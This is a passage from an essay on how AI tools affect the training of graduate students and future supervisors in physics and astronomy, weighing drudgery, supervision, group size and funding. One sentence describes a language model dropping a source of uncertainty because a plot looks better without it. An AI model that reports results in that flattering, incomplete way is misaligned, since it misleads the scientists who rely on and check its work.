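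The possibility that AI will make experts unnecessary isn't a good reason to stop training them. A doctorate and a postdoc together can easily take eight or ten years, so a student who starts now might become an expert just as the need for experts disappears. In that case, the field will have spent some money educating people who can do other things. But if a field stops training students and then turns out to need them as supervisors, it will take about a decade to produce the first replacements, with fewer people left to teach them. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoc at the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that if a generation lacks these skills, science could disappear in 50 years "because nobody will know how to do anything".

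This argument supports training some juniors, but not necessarily as many as now. For a field to stay the same size, each professor has to train only one future professor on average, and most supervise many more students. A field could therefore admit far fewer students and still have enough successors. But it would have to pick the right students when they are 22, and nobody is very good at that.

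### Earlier tools and earlier drudgery

An obvious reply to Karamanis is that tools have been removing drudgery from science for centuries. Astronomers once employed people called computers to do sums on paper. At Harvard, women marked each galaxy by hand on glass photographic plates of the sky. Muriel Mussells Seyfert counted 431 galaxies in one circle on a plate from 1934, and her uncredited work helped to estimate the mass of the Coma Cluster, an early hint of dark matter. Nobody thinks astronomers understand the universe less because they no longer count galaxies this way.

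The history is less reassuring when you look at who did the work. The Harvard computers were mostly a separate, exploited workforce, and the observatory didn't hire them to become professors. Machines could therefore take over the counting without interrupting the training of the people in charge. In a modern laboratory, by contrast, the person who does the tedious work is usually also expected to lead the next project. Even at Harvard, the tedious work gave some women their only way into astronomy.

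Language models are also less reliable than calculators. A scientist who uses a calculator doesn't need to be good at long division, because the calculator is practically never wrong. A language model can drop a source of uncertainty because the plot looks better without it, and only someone who understands the plot will notice. A calculator also leaves the choice of method to the person. Karamanis objects when a student lets AI choose the method and decide what the data mean, but he uses AI himself and sees no harm in asking it for a forgotten plotting command or trying out an idea on it.

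Students might learn what they need by directing an AI, though von Hippel argues that prompting trains different skills. Schwartz's experience supports this. Claude was bad at estimating how long a calculation would take, so over the summer Schwartz learned when to let it continue and when to push it towards a better method. Students will probably need that skill, but he couldn't have used it to discover that the formula for the jets came from the wrong physical system.

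It is harder to say how much of the drudgery a student needs. Karamanis says you can't know in advance which afternoon of debugging will teach you something, so you can't skip the useless ones. This is the weakest part of his case, because he supports it with a parable and his observations of students in his field, neither of which measures learning. Zinner points out that Schwartz's weeks of coding never led him to the better algorithm, though they may have taught him something else. Two weeks spent chasing a factor of two might teach a student to check conventions, but a good teacher could perhaps teach the same lesson in two days. Physics courses already do something like this with textbook exercises, which are much shorter than research but still require students to do the work themselves.

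### Three ways to train the next supervisors

In his October essay, Schwartz admits, "I still don't know how to train graduate students." One suggestion is to leave routine work to AI and have students supervise it from the start. They would learn to plan a project and check results years earlier than they do now. But to supervise the AI well, they would already need the skill in checking results that they are supposed to be learning. In the earlier example of a 100-hour calculation, where the AI was right 30 percent of the time, using it saved time only if the person checking missed fewer than about 9 percent of the wrong answers. Few second-year students could manage that, since even Schwartz overlooked the wrong formula at first.

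A better model would make the problem less visible. By the same calculation, a model that was right 80 percent of the time would save time on average even if the student missed every mistake. The laboratory would then look more productive, although one result in five would be wrong.

AI doesn't always free students for more interesting work, either. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* describes a doctoral student who studies how groups of fish behave around coral reefs. She tracks them with computer vision, which works unevenly on underwater footage, so her project keeps drifting away from the ecological question she started with.

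Students could practise supervision more safely on work whose faults are already known. Schwartz's third-day draft would be a good exercise, because it looks professional and he knows where the central formula goes wrong. A student who found the fault unaided would show the ability a supervisor needs.

Another option is smaller research groups. A professor with ten hours a week for students can give six students an hour and forty minutes each, or two students five hours each. With AI doing more of the laboratory's technical work, the professor could keep only two students and teach them far better, but only if supervising the AI doesn't use up the hours saved. Smaller groups would also give fewer people a chance to train, and students would lose some of the colleagues they now learn from.

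The third possibility is to separate training from research. Students would do some projects without AI, and the results wouldn't have to be new. This follows most directly from Karamanis's argument. He says that the colleagues who use AI well learned the slow way first, so they can explain every line of their code and could still work without AI, though more slowly. Students could then supervise AI in their later years. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because students wouldn't have to catch AI's errors before learning to recognize them.

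One of its two practical problems is that it can hurt a student's career. A student who spends a year on a training project may have one paper when Bob has three, and hiring committees count papers. Karamanis thinks Bob is responding rationally to these incentives. In *The Machines Are Fine, So Is Using Them*, a reply written with Claude's help, Vass (2026) blames the academic system and defends using the tools. Karamanis and Vass disagree less than their titles suggest. If committees asked candidates to explain their papers step by step, without a computer, Bob would have a reason to learn what Alice knows.

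The other problem is money. In *When the Work Stops Making the Worker*, Downes (2026) discusses an essay by Carlo Iacono, who argues that academic labour will have to mean work done to develop the person doing it. Downes concludes that we will have to pay people to spend years on problems a machine can solve in minutes. Research grants currently hide much of this cost. Suppose, again with invented amounts, that a student costs $60,000 a year and produces results that would otherwise cost $40,000. The net cost of training her is then $20,000. If AI can produce the same results for $2,000, that net cost rises to $58,000, and a funder that pays only for results would stop paying for her. This would happen even though her salary and education hadn't changed.

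Somebody therefore has to decide that the training is worth paying for, and students are poorly placed to make that case themselves. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) addresses tenured computer scientists who are mourning their profession. He tells them to work out whether society pays them for new knowledge, solutions to practical problems, or students with useful skills. If it is mainly for solutions, they will find it increasingly hard to justify having a doctoral student. He also thinks they have a duty of care to their students in the meantime and should be making plans for them now.
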